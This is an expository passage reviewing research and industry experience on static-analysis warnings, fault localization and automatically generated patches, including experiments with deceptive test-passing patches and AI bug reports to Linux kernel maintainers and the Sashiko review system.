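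*A Systematic Literature Review of Actionable Alert Identification Techniques* (Heckman and Williams, 2010) cites a figure of about 40 static analysis warnings per 1,000 lines of code, and studies in which 35% to 91% of warnings were wrong or not worth fixing. At five minutes each, 1,000 warnings would take one person more than ten working days to inspect.

### From a code path to a warning

Infer, Facebook's static analysis tool, found a typical defect in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Line 2778 of one file stores the result of a function that supplies a time, and line 2780 reads the length of that result. But the function sometimes returns *null*, meaning no value, and trying to read part of a null value usually crashes the program.

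Neither line looks wrong, because the null comes from another function several calls further down. Infer analyses each function separately and keeps a short summary of what that function can do, such as "may return null", which it uses wherever the function is called. Here the summary includes a possible null that line 2780 doesn't handle, so Infer reports a possible crash there and identifies line 2778 as where the null arrived. The full path behind the warning has 61 steps.

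This warning includes a location and a diagnosis but no remedy. The programmer has to check that the path can occur, then decide what the program should do when the time value is missing. Stopping with an error message might be right. Filling in a default time would also prevent the crash and silence the warning, but the program could then record a false date. OpenSSL's developers fixed this defect and the 14 others that the Infer team reported.

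A false warning can look just as convincing. Kremenek, Ashcraft and colleagues (2004), in *Correlation Exploitation in Error Ranking*, describe functions that acquire a lock if a setting is on, do some work, and release the lock if the same setting is on. Only two paths are possible, one with the setting on and one with it off. Early versions of their checkers treated the two conditions as independent and followed four paths, including one that acquires the lock and never releases it.

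### True warnings that programmers called false

By the end of 2009, Coverity had sold its static analysis tool to about 700 customers. Before a sale, its engineers ran the tool on the customer's code and presented the results within hours. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010) recall programmers in these meetings who rejected true warnings because they misunderstood the programming language they used. One insisted that the rules of C allow a program to write one place past the end of an array. Another saw no harm in using memory the program had already freed, because nothing had allocated new memory in between.

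Mistakes that bad were uncommon. More often, programmers did not understand a warning and marked it as false without looking further. Coverity responded by dropping some kinds of analysis. For years it did not report concurrency errors, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. The tool could find them fairly easily, but Coverity could not explain them to many of its users. The company also came to prefer errors that need little analysis, because programmers have to repeat the analysis by hand to check a warning.

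According to Bessey and colleagues, people began to ignore the tool when more than about 30% of its warnings were false, and Coverity aimed for less than 20% in its established checks. Programmers usually call this share the false-positive rate, but it is one minus the precision, not the false-alarm rate. Early mistakes did the most damage, because people tended to dismiss the tool if the first three or so warnings were false.

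The 30% figure comes from one company's experience with its customers, not from an experiment. It also depends partly on the customers' judgement. People who distrust a tool are quicker to call a complicated true warning false, which makes the tool look worse and lowers their trust further.

Leaving a defect alone may also be the best decision, even when a warning locates and diagnoses it correctly. Companies with more than about 1,000 reported bugs often recorded the existing ones and fixed only new ones. Much of the affected code had not changed in years, and any repair risked breaking something that worked.

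### Effective false positives at Google

Google judged its warnings by how programmers responded to them. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) defines an *effective false positive* as any warning that the user chooses not to act on. This includes a correct warning that the programmer misunderstands and ignores, but not a mistaken one if the programmer makes the suggested change anyway because it makes the code easier to read.

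This definition suits a company that wants programmers to keep using its tools, and it gives the people who write the checks a reason to explain them well. But it is a poor measure of whether warnings are correct. A check that flags trivial problems with easy fixes can score better than one that finds serious defects that are hard to understand.

According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018), Google's limit on effective false positives depends on where the warnings appear. Warnings that stop a program from building must include no effective false positives. The limit is 10% for warnings shown during *code review*, when a colleague examines a change before it joins the shared code. The article describes the 10% limit as a somewhat arbitrary choice at first.

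Even so, the 10% limit is strict. By the break-even formula for imperfect aids, it implies that a bad warning does nine times as much harm as a good one does good, compared with only about 2.3 times for Coverity's 30% limit.

Tricorder, the system that displays the warnings in code review, collects reactions through buttons. A reviewer can click "Please fix" to ask the author to deal with a warning, and the author can apply a suggested fix directly. Either of them can click "Not useful", which lets them send a complaint to the team responsible for the check. Google then calculates

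not-useful rate = "Not useful" clicks / ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix" clicks).

A check whose "Not useful" rate reaches 10% goes on probation, and one above 25% may be switched off immediately. In early 2018, Tricorder was receiving about 250 "Not useful" clicks, more than 5,000 "Please fix" clicks and about 3,000 applied fixes a day, for a "Not useful" rate of about 3%.

The 97% figure is based on clicks, so it doesn't measure how many warnings programmers acted on. Someone who ignores a warning may click nothing, so many effective false positives are not counted. Some successes are missing too, because authors often fix a problem before the reviewer sees it. Sadowski and colleagues treat the clicks as a signal of annoyance, which is a safer reading.

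The complaints were useful even when they were wrong. One check flagged calls that passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function. About once a week, a programmer complained that the check had miscounted, since the number of arguments matched the number of placeholders. The check's location and analysis were correct every time, but its message didn't explain that the function accepted only %s placeholders, and the programmers had used other kinds. Google added this to the message, and the complaints stopped. For another check, 75% of the complaints came from misread wording.

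### Fixes that explain the problem

Google encourages people who write checks to attach a fix to each warning. Its first compile-time check for Java concerned a function that takes a value and an error message and stops the program if the value is null. Some programmers had put the two arguments in the wrong order, so the function tested the error message, which is never null. When the tool finds this mistake, the right fix is almost certainly to swap the arguments.

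Before turning on such a check, Google ran it over all of its code, generated the fixes automatically, tested them and sent them to the teams that owned the code. In a survey of programmers who received these fixes, 57% were happy to get them, 41% were neutral and 2% complained of needless work.

In code review, programmers previewed suggested fixes much more often than they clicked the button to apply them. For one group of Java checks, the number of previews rose and fell with reviewers' "Please fix" clicks. Sadowski and colleagues suspect that programmers often opened the preview to see what the reviewer wanted, then made the change in their own editor.

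A suggested fix can therefore help explain a bug, because the corrected line shows what was wrong with the original. An overseer who received only the bug's location would lose this help. But this works only if the fix is right, as it nearly always is for two swapped arguments. A programmer who learned about the restaurant's bug from its bad patch would wrongly conclude that the program had miscounted the guests.

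### An overnight list or a comment during review

Google's earlier attempts failed even though the warnings were often true. In 2006 it began running FindBugs, a tool that looks for common mistakes in Java, every night on all its Java code. The results were listed on a web page. The tool found hundreds of bugs, but few programmers visited the page. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the backlog. They reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746 of them (44%), but only 640 of the 3,954 (16%) led to a fix.

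Facebook had a similar start with Infer, which ran overnight on the company's entire Android app. The Infer team reviewed the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 of them to the programmers who seemed best able to fix them. The team believed that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false, yet programmers acted on almost none. Facebook then ran the same analysis on each proposed change and posted new problems as comments in the code review, and programmers fixed more than 70% of those problems.

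Facebook's programmers gave two explanations. Someone who receives a warning about old code has to put aside their current work and remember how the old code works, whereas an author in code review is already thinking about the lines being flagged. A warning during review is also more likely to reach the right person, since the author of a new change is easy to identify and the author of an old one may have left the company. Hospital clinicians complained similarly about prompts that appeared when they had opened a patient's chart for another purpose.

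The contrast did not come from a controlled experiment, and the two sets of warnings differed in more than their timing. The overnight list covered code already in use, where testing and user complaints had probably exposed the worst defects. Google's surveys found a similar pattern, with programmers judging 74% of the problems that stopped a build to be real, compared with 21% of those in code that had already passed review. Some of the warnings on an overnight list may therefore deserve less attention.

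A fix rate also doesn't measure whether the fixes were correct. Facebook counted a code review warning as acted on if the author changed the code so that the warning disappeared. In the OpenSSL example, an author who filled in a false default time would have raised the fix rate.

The warnings with the highest fix rate aren't always the most valuable. Facebook's programmers fixed only about half of Infer's warnings about concurrency, but said they appreciated them because such errors are hard to track down in other ways. Coverity had dropped similar warnings because they were too hard to explain. They may have been more useful at Facebook because a group of engineers there had asked for the analysis. The group was converting part of the Android app to do several things at once, so they expected these errors and had a reason to study the reports.

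### Putting likely bugs first

A well-timed warning can still be false, so a company can also rank warnings by how likely they are to matter, or filter some out, before anyone reads them. With a ranking, a programmer can start at the top and stop when too many of the warnings are false.

Kremenek and Engler (2003), in *Z-Ranking*, introduced a statistical way of ranking. It relies on the fact that most code obeys the rule that the tool is checking. If a rule holds in nearly every place, a rare exception is probably a bug. If it seems to fail in many places, the tool has probably misunderstood the code. Suppose that a check examines n places, that s of them pass, and that a share p would normally pass. The score is

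z = (s/n − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p at 0.9, z is about 10.4 when 999 of 1,000 places pass, so the single warning goes near the top of the list. When only 6 of 10 pass, z is about −3.2, so the four warnings go near the bottom.

This reasoning can fail because programmers who do not know a rule may break it repeatedly. Kremenek and colleagues found individual routines in the Linux operating system with 17, 23 and 28 true violations of one rule about when a function may pause. A method that treats a burst of warnings as a sign of an error in the tool could rank such bugs lower.

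Their own method instead updates the ranking each time a programmer judges a warning. It works because true warnings tend to occur near other true ones, and false near false. In the Linux data, 65% of all warnings were true. If one warning in a function proved true, another in the same function was true 91% of the time, and if one proved false, another was false 78% of the time. Compared with inspecting warnings in random order, the updated ranking reduced the number of false warnings people had to read by a factor of two to eight.

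Only 35% of the Linux warnings shared a function with another warning, so the method also has to use weaker links, such as being in the same file or directory. It also depends on the programmer's verdicts, so if someone calls a true warning false because it is hard to understand, as Coverity's customers did, the method will rank related true warnings lower too.

### A filter that had seen the answers

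Other researchers trained filters on past warnings. A warning can be accurate and still not lead to a repair, so it matters which of these a filter is trained to predict. *Predicting Accurate and Actionable Static Analysis Warnings*, by Ruthruff, Penix and colleagues, treated false warnings and true but neglected ones as separate problems. Many later filters aimed only to find *actionable* warnings, the ones that programmers would fix.

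Some of these filters seemed almost perfect. They used 23 "Golden Features", such as the age of the file and the type of warning, which earlier researchers had selected from 116 candidates. In *Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools*, Kang, Aw and Lo (2022) repeated the tests on FindBugs warnings from nine Java projects, got the same excellent results, and then looked for the reason.

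The first flaw was *data leakage*, which means that a filter receives information during a test that it would not have in real use. Several features measured how many related warnings, such as those in the same file, had turned out to be actionable. The earlier researchers had worked this out from the state of the code about two years later. They had also counted the warning that the filter was supposed to judge, so the features contained part of the answer.

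The second flaw was that most of the test warnings had also been in the training data with the same labels. Only 2,615 of 15,695 were new. A crude program did well without any analysis by copying the label of a training warning of the same type in the same part of the code.

The table shows the effect on the F1 score, which combines precision with the hit rate and is 1 for a perfect filter.

| Filter and test | Average F1 |
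|---|---|
| Golden Features, original test | 0.88 |
| Copying labels from the training data, original test | 0.75 |
| Golden Features without the leaked features | 0.38 |
| Golden Features without leaked features or duplicates | 0.31 |
| Golden Features with the leaky features rebuilt, no duplicates | 0.38 |
| Calling every warning actionable, same repaired test | 0.43 |

In the repaired test, the filter had a lower F1 score than a rule that keeps every warning. That comparison is a little unfair, because F1 gives no credit for removing false warnings, and the filter did separate actionable warnings from false ones slightly better than chance. But it would have been a bad tool to rely on, because on average it discarded 43% of the actionable warnings, and only 32% of the warnings it kept were actionable.

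The labels were unreliable as well. The earlier studies had labeled a warning actionable if it had disappeared two years later, and a false alarm if it was still there. Kang and colleagues inspected 1,357 warnings that had disappeared and could confirm that programmers had fixed the problem in only about half of them. Another 13% were false alarms, and for 38% the evidence was unclear, often because someone had rewritten the code for another purpose. Waiting four years instead of two raised the average share of warnings labeled actionable from 40% to 54%, and in one project from 10% to 66%.

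Warnings that stayed in the code were no easier to interpret. In 11 projects whose programmers listed false alarms, the lists covered an average of only 31% of the remaining warnings. Programmers may never have looked at most of the others. When the researchers kept only the confirmed actionable warnings, the filter improved and narrowly beat keeping every warning, so poor labels had made it look less useful than it was.

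### Language models as filters

A language model can sort warnings by reading each one and the surrounding code, without hand-picked features. For example, it might recognise that the two conditions around a lock are always both true or both false. But it can also discard true warnings, and the share of false warnings it removes does not measure how often it does this.

The checkers that Kremenek and colleagues studied show why both numbers matter. On Linux, their null-pointer checker produced 122 true warnings and 48 false ones, while one of their lock checkers produced 16 true and 50 false. Suppose a language model removed 90% of the false warnings and 10% of the true ones from each list.

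| | Warnings before | Precision before | Warnings after | Precision after | True warnings lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null-pointer checker | 170 | 72% | about 115 | 96% | about 12 |
| Lock checker | 66 | 24% | about 19 | 74% | about 2 |

The same filter works much better for the lock checker. It removes 45 false warnings and about two real bugs from that checker's list, compared with 43 false warnings and about 12 real bugs from the null-pointer list. If a missed bug could let an attacker into the system, the filter might not be worth using even for the lock checker.

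Moving doubtful warnings to the bottom of the list is safer than deleting them, because a programmer can overrule a false warning that the model keeps but never sees a true one that it deletes. Checking a random sample of the doubtful warnings by hand would help estimate how many real bugs the model is rejecting.

Data leakage is also a risk, because a language model trained on public code may have seen a later version of the program with the bug fixed, and could recognise a true warning from memory. A fair test therefore needs warnings about code written after the model's training ended, with people checking each label.

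## Programmers given a suspect line or a candidate patch

The figures from Google and Facebook show which warnings programmers acted on, but not what they would have done with a different kind of help. Controlled experiments can test this by giving some programmers only the location of a bug and others a patch for it. Most of these experiments used repair tools from before language models, so the tools' accuracy is out of date, but people's reactions to being shown the right line or a bad patch have probably changed less.

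### Ranking lines by the tests that run them

*Fault localization* tools look for the place in a program that causes a failure. The *spectrum-based* kind runs the program's tests and records which lines each test executes. The idea, as *How Helpful Are Automated Debugging Tools?* explains, is that code that runs mostly in failing tests is more likely to be faulty than code that runs mostly in passing ones. Tarantula, a well-known technique from 2002, gives each line a score:

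suspiciousness = F / (F + P)

F is the share of failing tests that run the line, and P is the share of passing tests that run it. A line that only failing tests run scores 1, and a line that only passing tests run scores 0.

Suppose the restaurant's booking program has four tests, and only the one in which every guest cancels fails.

| What the line does | No one cancels (passes) | One guest cancels (passes) | Guest uses a voucher (passes) | Everyone cancels (fails) | Score |
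|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a cancelled guest | | runs | | runs | 0.75 |
| Divides the price by the number of guests | runs | runs | runs | runs | 0.50 |
| Applies a voucher | | | runs | | 0 |

The line that removes a cancelled guest ranks first, although it works properly. The faulty division ranks second because every test runs it. The ranking contains a clue, since cancellations emptied the guest list, but the tool gives no diagnosis, so the programmer has to work out the connection.

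### How much a ranked list helps

*Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (Parnin and Orso, 2011) tested such a list on 34 graduate students, some with industry experience. In the main experiment, 24 of them had 30 minutes for each of two bugs, using Tarantula's ranking for one and only ordinary debugging tools for the other. The first bug, in the game Tetris, made a square block rise when the player tried to rotate it. The second made NanoXML, a library for reading XML files, report that two matching tags did not match.

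The list made no significant difference to the average time for either bug, but it seemed to help the ten students who fixed both. Among them, those who had the list for Tetris fixed that bug in 8 minutes 51 seconds on average, compared with 14 minutes 28 seconds for those without it. Parnin and Orso call the ten students experts, but identified them by their results in the same experiment, which makes the finding less reliable.

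The students found NanoXML harder than Tetris, and the list did not clearly help them with it. The faulty line was 83rd on the NanoXML list but 7th on the Tetris list. The NanoXML error message also showed the chain of calls that led to the failure, so even students without the list had a place to start.

Ten other students received the list for both bugs. For half of them, the researchers moved the faulty Tetris line down to 35th place and the faulty NanoXML line up to 16th. Neither change had a significant effect, though one would have been hard to detect with groups of five. Four students overcame the worse Tetris ranking by opening the third line on the list, which was close enough to help because it was in the same function as the bug.

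Even seeing the exact line was rarely enough for a student to understand the bug. Ten students in the main experiment opened the faulty line, according to the tool's logs, but only one then stopped using the list. The others kept using it for another ten minutes on average. A faulty line often looks normal by itself, and students said they wanted to see the variables' values when the line ran and to know why the tool had listed it.

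The list may also have kept some students from choosing a bad remedy by showing them where the bug was. The Tetris bug came from a wrong setting for the number of ways a square block can turn. Several students without the list left that setting alone and changed the rotation code so that the block no longer rose. None of the students with the list did this. Parnin and Orso treat the difference as a preliminary observation.

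Later results were much more favourable to ranked lists. In *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful* (2016), Xia, Bao and colleagues tested 36 professional programmers from two Chinese companies on 16 real bugs in Java projects. The researchers made up the lists so that they could control their accuracy. Each list had ten lines, with the fault in the top five for one group and in the bottom five for another. A third group had no list.

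| | Fault in top five | Fault sixth to tenth | No list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 98% | 94% | 77% |
| Average time per fixed bug | 11.4 minutes | 16.4 minutes | 26.5 minutes |

All the differences in time were statistically significant. About three-quarters of the programmers with a list checked the first five lines in order, but only a third kept to that order for the sixth. This may explain why Parnin and Orso saw no gain from moving a fault from 83rd to 16th on the list, since few people would have read that far in either case.

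One of the bugs was a line that divided a whole number by two and lost the fraction. All three programmers without a list failed to fix it, while all three with the better list succeeded within 17 minutes. One of those who failed had correctly guessed from the test that some calculation was losing precision, but he couldn't find which one because the program had too many to check.

These lists were better than a real tool's would be, because the fault was always among the ten lines. The researchers chose the other lines at random from those the tests had run, and such lines may be easier to dismiss than the plausible ones a real tool would pick. The experiment therefore shows how accurate a list should be, but it doesn't measure how much the tools of 2016 helped.

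### A location compared with good and bad patches

*Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (Tao, Kim and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment comparing programmers who were given a bug's location with programmers who were given a good or bad patch. The 95 participants were 44 graduate students, 28 software engineers and 23 people, nearly all developers, hired through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. They worked on five real bugs, four in Rhino, which runs JavaScript programs, and one in a mathematics library.

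For each bug, a participant saw either the name of the faulty method (a named block of code) or one of two patches from automatic repair programs. Both patches passed all the tests. In an earlier survey, 85 developers and students had ranked the patches by acceptability, and the researchers called the preferred one "high-quality" and the other "low-quality". The researchers warned participants that a patch might not fix the bug.

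| Help given | Fixes submitted | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the faulty method | 109 | 48% | 17.3 minutes |
| High-quality patch | 116 | 71% | 14.7 minutes |
| Low-quality patch | 112 | 33% | 16.3 minutes |

After adjusting for the bug and the participant, Tao and colleagues found that the odds of a correct fix were 3.5 times as high for participants given a high-quality patch as for those given only the method's name. The fall in accuracy with low-quality patches was not quite significant (p = 0.09). The type of help had no significant effect on time. People with a bad patch took about as long as the others but were more often wrong, so completion time alone would not have revealed the problem.

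One of the low-quality patches was for a crash that occurred when Rhino looked up an item that was not in a list. The patch removed the lookup, which stopped the crash but also kept Rhino from retrieving the item when it did exist. The high-quality patch kept the lookup but first checked that the item was there.

High-quality patches helped most with the hardest bug. Among people given the high-quality patch, 70% of the submitted fixes were correct, while no one in the other two groups fixed the bug. The correct fix was to add a missing condition five lines above the line that crashed. For the easiest bug, people given only the method's name did better than people given either patch.

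The comparison slightly favours the patches, because a patch usually points to a particular line and a method can contain many lines. Some of the benefit of a high-quality patch may therefore have come from its more precise location. This makes the result for low-quality patches more worrying, since participants given those patches also had a more precise location and still seem to have done worse.

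Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* by telling all 12 participants, who were doctoral students at MIT, the exact faulty line. Each participant tried to fix two bugs in C programs, and half of them also received five patches for each bug. All five patches passed the tests, but only one was correct.

The students with patches produced about as many correct fixes as the others and were no faster. Seven of their 12 submissions were exact copies of a supplied patch, and most of those copied a wrong one. For one bug, the correct patch disabled a whole block of code, and students spent only about 3% of their time looking at patches that changed that much code. The results suggest that a correct remedy is of little use to people who can't tell it from four wrong ones, though the experiment was too small to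 rule out a moderate benefit.

### Wrong patches that pass every test

Passing the tests is weak evidence that a patch is right, because a test suite checks only some of what a program should do. Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024), in *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, studied this problem with 40 students who had a median of six years' programming experience. Each student worked on four of nine real bugs in Java projects, with about 30 minutes per bug.

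All the students had the project's tests, and the failing ones quickly led them to the right method. For one bug, a student had only the tests. For the other three, the student also saw a suggested patch, which was either the project's own fix or a repair tool's patch that was correct or "deceptive". A deceptive patch passed all the project's tests without properly fixing the bug. The researchers did not tell the students which kind of patch they had. The table leaves out the project's own fixes, which had much the same effect as correct patches from a tool.

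| Suggested patch | Correct fix | Wrong fix that passed the tests | Fix that failed the tests | No fix submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Deceptive | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The fall from 15 correct fixes to 8 could be due to chance, but the rise from 6 hidden errors to 27 almost certainly is not. Without a patch, 15 students submitted nothing, which at least left the bug visibly unsolved. With a deceptive patch, only three submitted nothing, and most submitted a wrong fix that looked finished. So 68% of the students given a deceptive patch accepted the wrong remedy, or slightly fewer if some wrote their own wrong fixes.

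The students did notice problems with the deceptive patches, rating their quality 6.1 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.8 for correct ones. One wrote that a patch seemed to be "treating symptoms rather than disease". More experienced students were no better at spotting the deceptive patches or at avoiding their effects.

Whether such a tool is worth having depends on whether getting more correct fixes matters more than avoiding hidden errors. A correct patch raised the share of correct fixes by about 60 percentage points, and a deceptive one lowered it by 17.5. By the break-even formula for imperfect aids, patches lead to more correct fixes if at least about 22% of them are right. But a correct patch reduced hidden errors by 15 points, while a deceptive one increased them by 52.5, so about 78% of patches must be right to avoid adding hidden errors.

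A tool with accuracy between those two figures would produce more correct fixes and more wrong ones that no test catches. Eladawy and colleagues report that developers judged 48% of the patches from Facebook's repair tool SapFix correct, which puts it in that range. The thresholds are rough, because they come from one small experiment with students working on unfamiliar code. Current AI writes correct patches far more often than these older tools did, but people may check its patches less carefully, as Rovira's experiment with military aids suggests.

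### Can a wrong patch still teach?

A wrong patch could still help a programmer by showing which condition or variable matters. The restaurant's bad patch, which counts an empty guest list as one guest, at least shows that the list can be empty. Some of Tao's participants said a low-quality patch had led them to the exact place or given them ideas. As a group, however, people with these patches did no better than people who had only the name of the method.

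Eladawy and colleagues asked students to explain the cause of each bug afterwards. After a deceptive patch, 30 of 40 explanations showed no real understanding of the bug, compared with 27 of 89 after a correct one. They do not give the figure for students without a patch, so it is unclear whether deceptive patches confused students or just did not help them understand the bugs.

Screen recordings from the MIT experiment suggest how a wrong patch can mislead. Students spent about 7.5% of their time searching the code for variables that appeared in the patches. One searched a whole file for a variable called "ht" because a patch checked its value, but the correct fix did not involve it. Six of the eight wrong patches added a check on a variable that the correct fix did not use. The patches targeted the correct condition, but Cambronero and colleagues had already told the students where it was.

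Wrong patches may be more useful as a source of questions than as proposed fixes. In one experiment, programmers who used a tool to filter candidate patches interactively fixed 62.5% more bugs and took 25.3% less time. They did not do significantly worse even when every patch was wrong. Filtering probably helps because programmers have to think about how the program should behave before accepting a patch.

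### Who sees the patch at Meta

The effect of a patch also depends on who has to look at it. Meta built a system that reads code review comments and drafts a patch for each one that calls for a change. A human reviewer has already supplied the location and usually the diagnosis, so the AI adds only the remedy. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes two randomised trials of the system in late 2024, both using GPT-4o, a leading model at the time.

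In the first trial, reviewers and authors both saw the patches. Code changes spent 5.5% longer in review than in a control group without AI patches, and reviewers spent 6.7% more time looking at the changes. Reviewers told the company they felt they had to check every patch before approving a change. They had pointed out a problem for the author to fix, and the system in effect gave them a second piece of code to review.

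In the second trial, the system collapsed the patches on reviewers' screens, so reviewers saw a patch only if they opened it, while authors still saw every patch in full. Time in review was only 0.4% longer than in the control group and reviewers' viewing time 1.2% longer, and both differences could be due to chance. In both trials, authors applied a patch for about 11% of the comments that called for a change, so hiding the patches from reviewers did not make authors use them less.

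Maddila and colleagues did not measure how many of the applied patches were correct, so these results do not show that reviewers' checks were useless. The results also do not show that the patches saved time, because the total time from when a change was published to the end of its review did not fall significantly in either trial. According to Maddila and colleagues, a similar system at Google asks reviewers to approve AI patches before authors see them, but Google has not reported how much time this takes.

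GPT-4o sometimes wrote patches that worked but used outdated functions that Meta's engineers had replaced with faster ones. Tests that check only a program's results would not catch this. Meta then trained its own model on 64,000 review comments and the changes programmers made in response. When Meta introduced this model for all code reviews in early 2025, the code's authors applied a patch for 19.7% of the comments that called for a change.

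Authors never saw a patch for many of those comments, because the system normally hid patches that failed automatic checks. They applied 28.7% of the patches they did see, though the true figure is probably somewhat higher because the system could miss patches that authors reworked before using. Even so, Meta's authors seem to have been much choosier than the students given deceptive patches. They were working on their own changes and could compare each patch with a colleague's comment, whereas the students had unfamiliar code and tests that every suggested patch passed.

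## AI bug reports to Linux and curl maintainers

The programmers at Meta were deciding on patches for code they had just written. Maintainers of open-source software, who decide what goes into a program that anyone can read and copy, get findings from strangers, sometimes about code more than ten years old. Maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and of curl, a tool and library for transferring data over the internet, have described this in detail. Curl has an estimated thirty billion installations.

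In March 2026 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel maintainer, told The Register that he had given an AI model a "really stupid prompt" and it had returned 60 problems with a fix for each. About a third of the fixes were wrong but "still pointed out a relatively real problem", according to Slashdot's summary of the interview, *Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs* (2026). The other two-thirds were right but needed tidying, better descriptions and some work to fit them into the kernel.

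That makes about 40 good patches and 20 bad ones attached to real problems. A maintainer who discarded the findings with bad patches would have missed 20 real problems, but one who couldn't tell good patches from bad would have risked accepting wrong fixes. By the rough thresholds from Eladawy's experiment with students, a tool whose patches are right two-thirds of the time produces more correct fixes and also more hidden errors.

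The trial is an expert's anecdote based on one prompt and one judge, and "relatively real" could include many minor problems. Kroah-Hartman also said the tools did well on simple error conditions, where the right fix is often obvious once someone has found the problem.

### What "a third wrong" refers to

In August 2026, Kroah-Hartman wrote that language models are very good at finding suspected security issues in the kernel, but that at least a third of their results are "flat out wrong or harmful", according to Linux Pro Magazine's *The Linux Kernel Dev Staging Area Now Rejects AI-Generated Patches*. In his slides for a talk, *LLMs and the kernel security process*, he says that even the best models are wrong a quarter of the time.

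The March and August figures count different things, so they don't show AI getting better or worse. In March he counted bad fixes for real problems, while in August he counted bad results, which can include reports of problems that don't exist. For a maintainer with 60 findings, the March figure means that all 60 point to code worth reading and 40 come with usable patches. If the August figure consists mostly of false reports, only about 40 point to code worth reading, and some of those will also have bad patches.

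### Rules for AI patches and security reports

The August figure came with a new rule for the kernel's staging area, which holds drivers that still need work. Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh (2026), said he would not allow patches there that were written with a language model's help. The only exception is for security fixes, which the contributor must prove work by testing them on the hardware the driver controls.

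The ban is mostly meant to help new developers learn. The staging area is full of easy cleanup jobs that teach them how the kernel project works, and they learn little if a model does the job. Kroah-Hartman himself uses AI elsewhere in the kernel. Rudra reports on the site It's FOSS that Kroah-Hartman's experiments with AI-assisted fuzzing, which feeds a program malformed input to make it fail, found real bugs in the kernel's file-sharing code.

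The exception for security fixes is more relevant here, because it makes the AI's pointer to a problem easy to accept but requires evidence for the remedy. A driver patch can look right and compile without errors, yet fail because the device does not behave as the code suggests. Someone who has only run a model over the source code may not own the device. A hardware test still covers only the situations that the contributor tries, so it can miss the kind of error found in the deceptive patches that passed every test.

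Kroah-Hartman's slides list several changes for security reports in general. The kernel's security team has started to document its *threat model*, a statement of which attackers and attacks the kernel is meant to withstand. The team also requires reporters to copy in the maintainers of the affected code and asks reporters for an initial patch.

Whether a bug is a security hole depends on the project's threat model as well as its code. Suppose a bug lets someone crash a computer, but only if they already have an administrator's powers. An AI tool may describe the bug accurately, but it is a security hole only if the kernel is supposed to protect the computer from its own administrator. Reporters have to guess whether it is until the project documents this.

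Duplicate reports caused a different problem. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. Researchers running similar tools on the same code were reporting the same flaws, and they could not see each other's reports because the list was private. If five people report the same bug, all five reports are correct, but four are useless. New kernel documentation therefore tells people to report most AI-found bugs publicly, since anyone else with the same tool could find them.

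Torvalds also asked reporters to "create a patch too" and add something to what the AI had done. Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* says the new documentation asks for concise details, evidence that the bug can be reproduced and, ideally, a tested patch.

A patch used to save the maintainer some typing and show that the reporter had understood the problem. It is much weaker evidence of understanding now that a model can write one in seconds. The important part of the request is therefore that the patch be tested, because an untested patch gives the maintainer one more thing to check.

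### How the Sashiko reviewer works

Kroah-Hartman's trial looked for bugs already in the kernel. Roman Gushchin and colleagues at Google developed Sashiko, an AI system that instead reviews changes before they go in. They announced it in March 2026 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports the kernel.

Developers propose kernel changes by email, and Sashiko collects the patches from the mailing lists. According to the Linux Foundation's *Sashiko*, a language model then works through eleven stages. In the first seven it looks at the patch from different angles:

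- the purpose of the change and its overall design
- whether the code does what its description claims
- the order in which the code runs, including what happens after an error
- the use of memory
- locks and other timing problems
- security
- the handling of hardware

The eighth stage merges duplicate concerns. The ninth compares them with concerns the model considered and dismissed, and keeps only those that pass a check against the code. The tenth verifies what is left and estimates how serious it is. The last turns it into an email with comments beside the relevant lines. A Sashiko comment therefore mainly gives a location and a diagnosis, though some also suggest a solution.

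The developers measured Sashiko's hit rate using the 1,000 most recent kernel changes labelled as fixing an earlier change. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sashiko found 53.6% of the bugs. Gushchin wrote that the figure had been in the low 30s a couple of months before the announcement. He also pointed out that no reviewer could reach 100%, because some bugs, such as performance problems, are almost impossible to see by reading the code.

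The developers tested Sashiko on bugs that human reviewers had missed, so people were bound to score zero. The Linux Foundation describes the result as in some sense above the human level for that reason, but a fair comparison would also need bugs that human reviewers caught, some of which Sashiko would presumably miss. The test shows that Sashiko can add a lot to human review, unless the model had seen many of the later fixes in its training data.

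False alarms are harder to count. Based on limited manual checks, the Linux Foundation puts them "well within 20% range" and says most of those are debatable. People who dealt with the comments gave higher estimates. Lorenzo Stoakes, who helps maintain the kernel's memory-management code, thought about half the comments were valid. In April, a graphics developer put Sashiko's "batting average" at about .500 in an exchange with Andrew Morton (2026), who oversees memory management.

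Part of the gap may come from differences in what people count as false. A comment can be true but irrelevant to the patch, or too trivial to act on. Gushchin wrote that Sashiko was rarely "dead wrong" but sometimes picked at details. Stoakes replied to the announcement that Sashiko had got quite a bit wrong and was "very confused" at times, although he was also about to fix some bugs it had found in his own work.

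### Counting by review or by comment

A few days later Morton went much further than Stoakes wanted. He said he would not accept a set of memory-management patches until its author had resolved or convincingly refuted every question from Sashiko.

Morton (2026) counted the replies to emails in which he had pointed patch authors to Sashiko's reviews. In 22 replies the author said the patches needed changes, in two the author said they did not, and one reply was unclear. Another 10 to 15 emails had no reply yet. Morton called this "a really high hit rate" and asked how anyone who cared about not adding bugs could ignore it.

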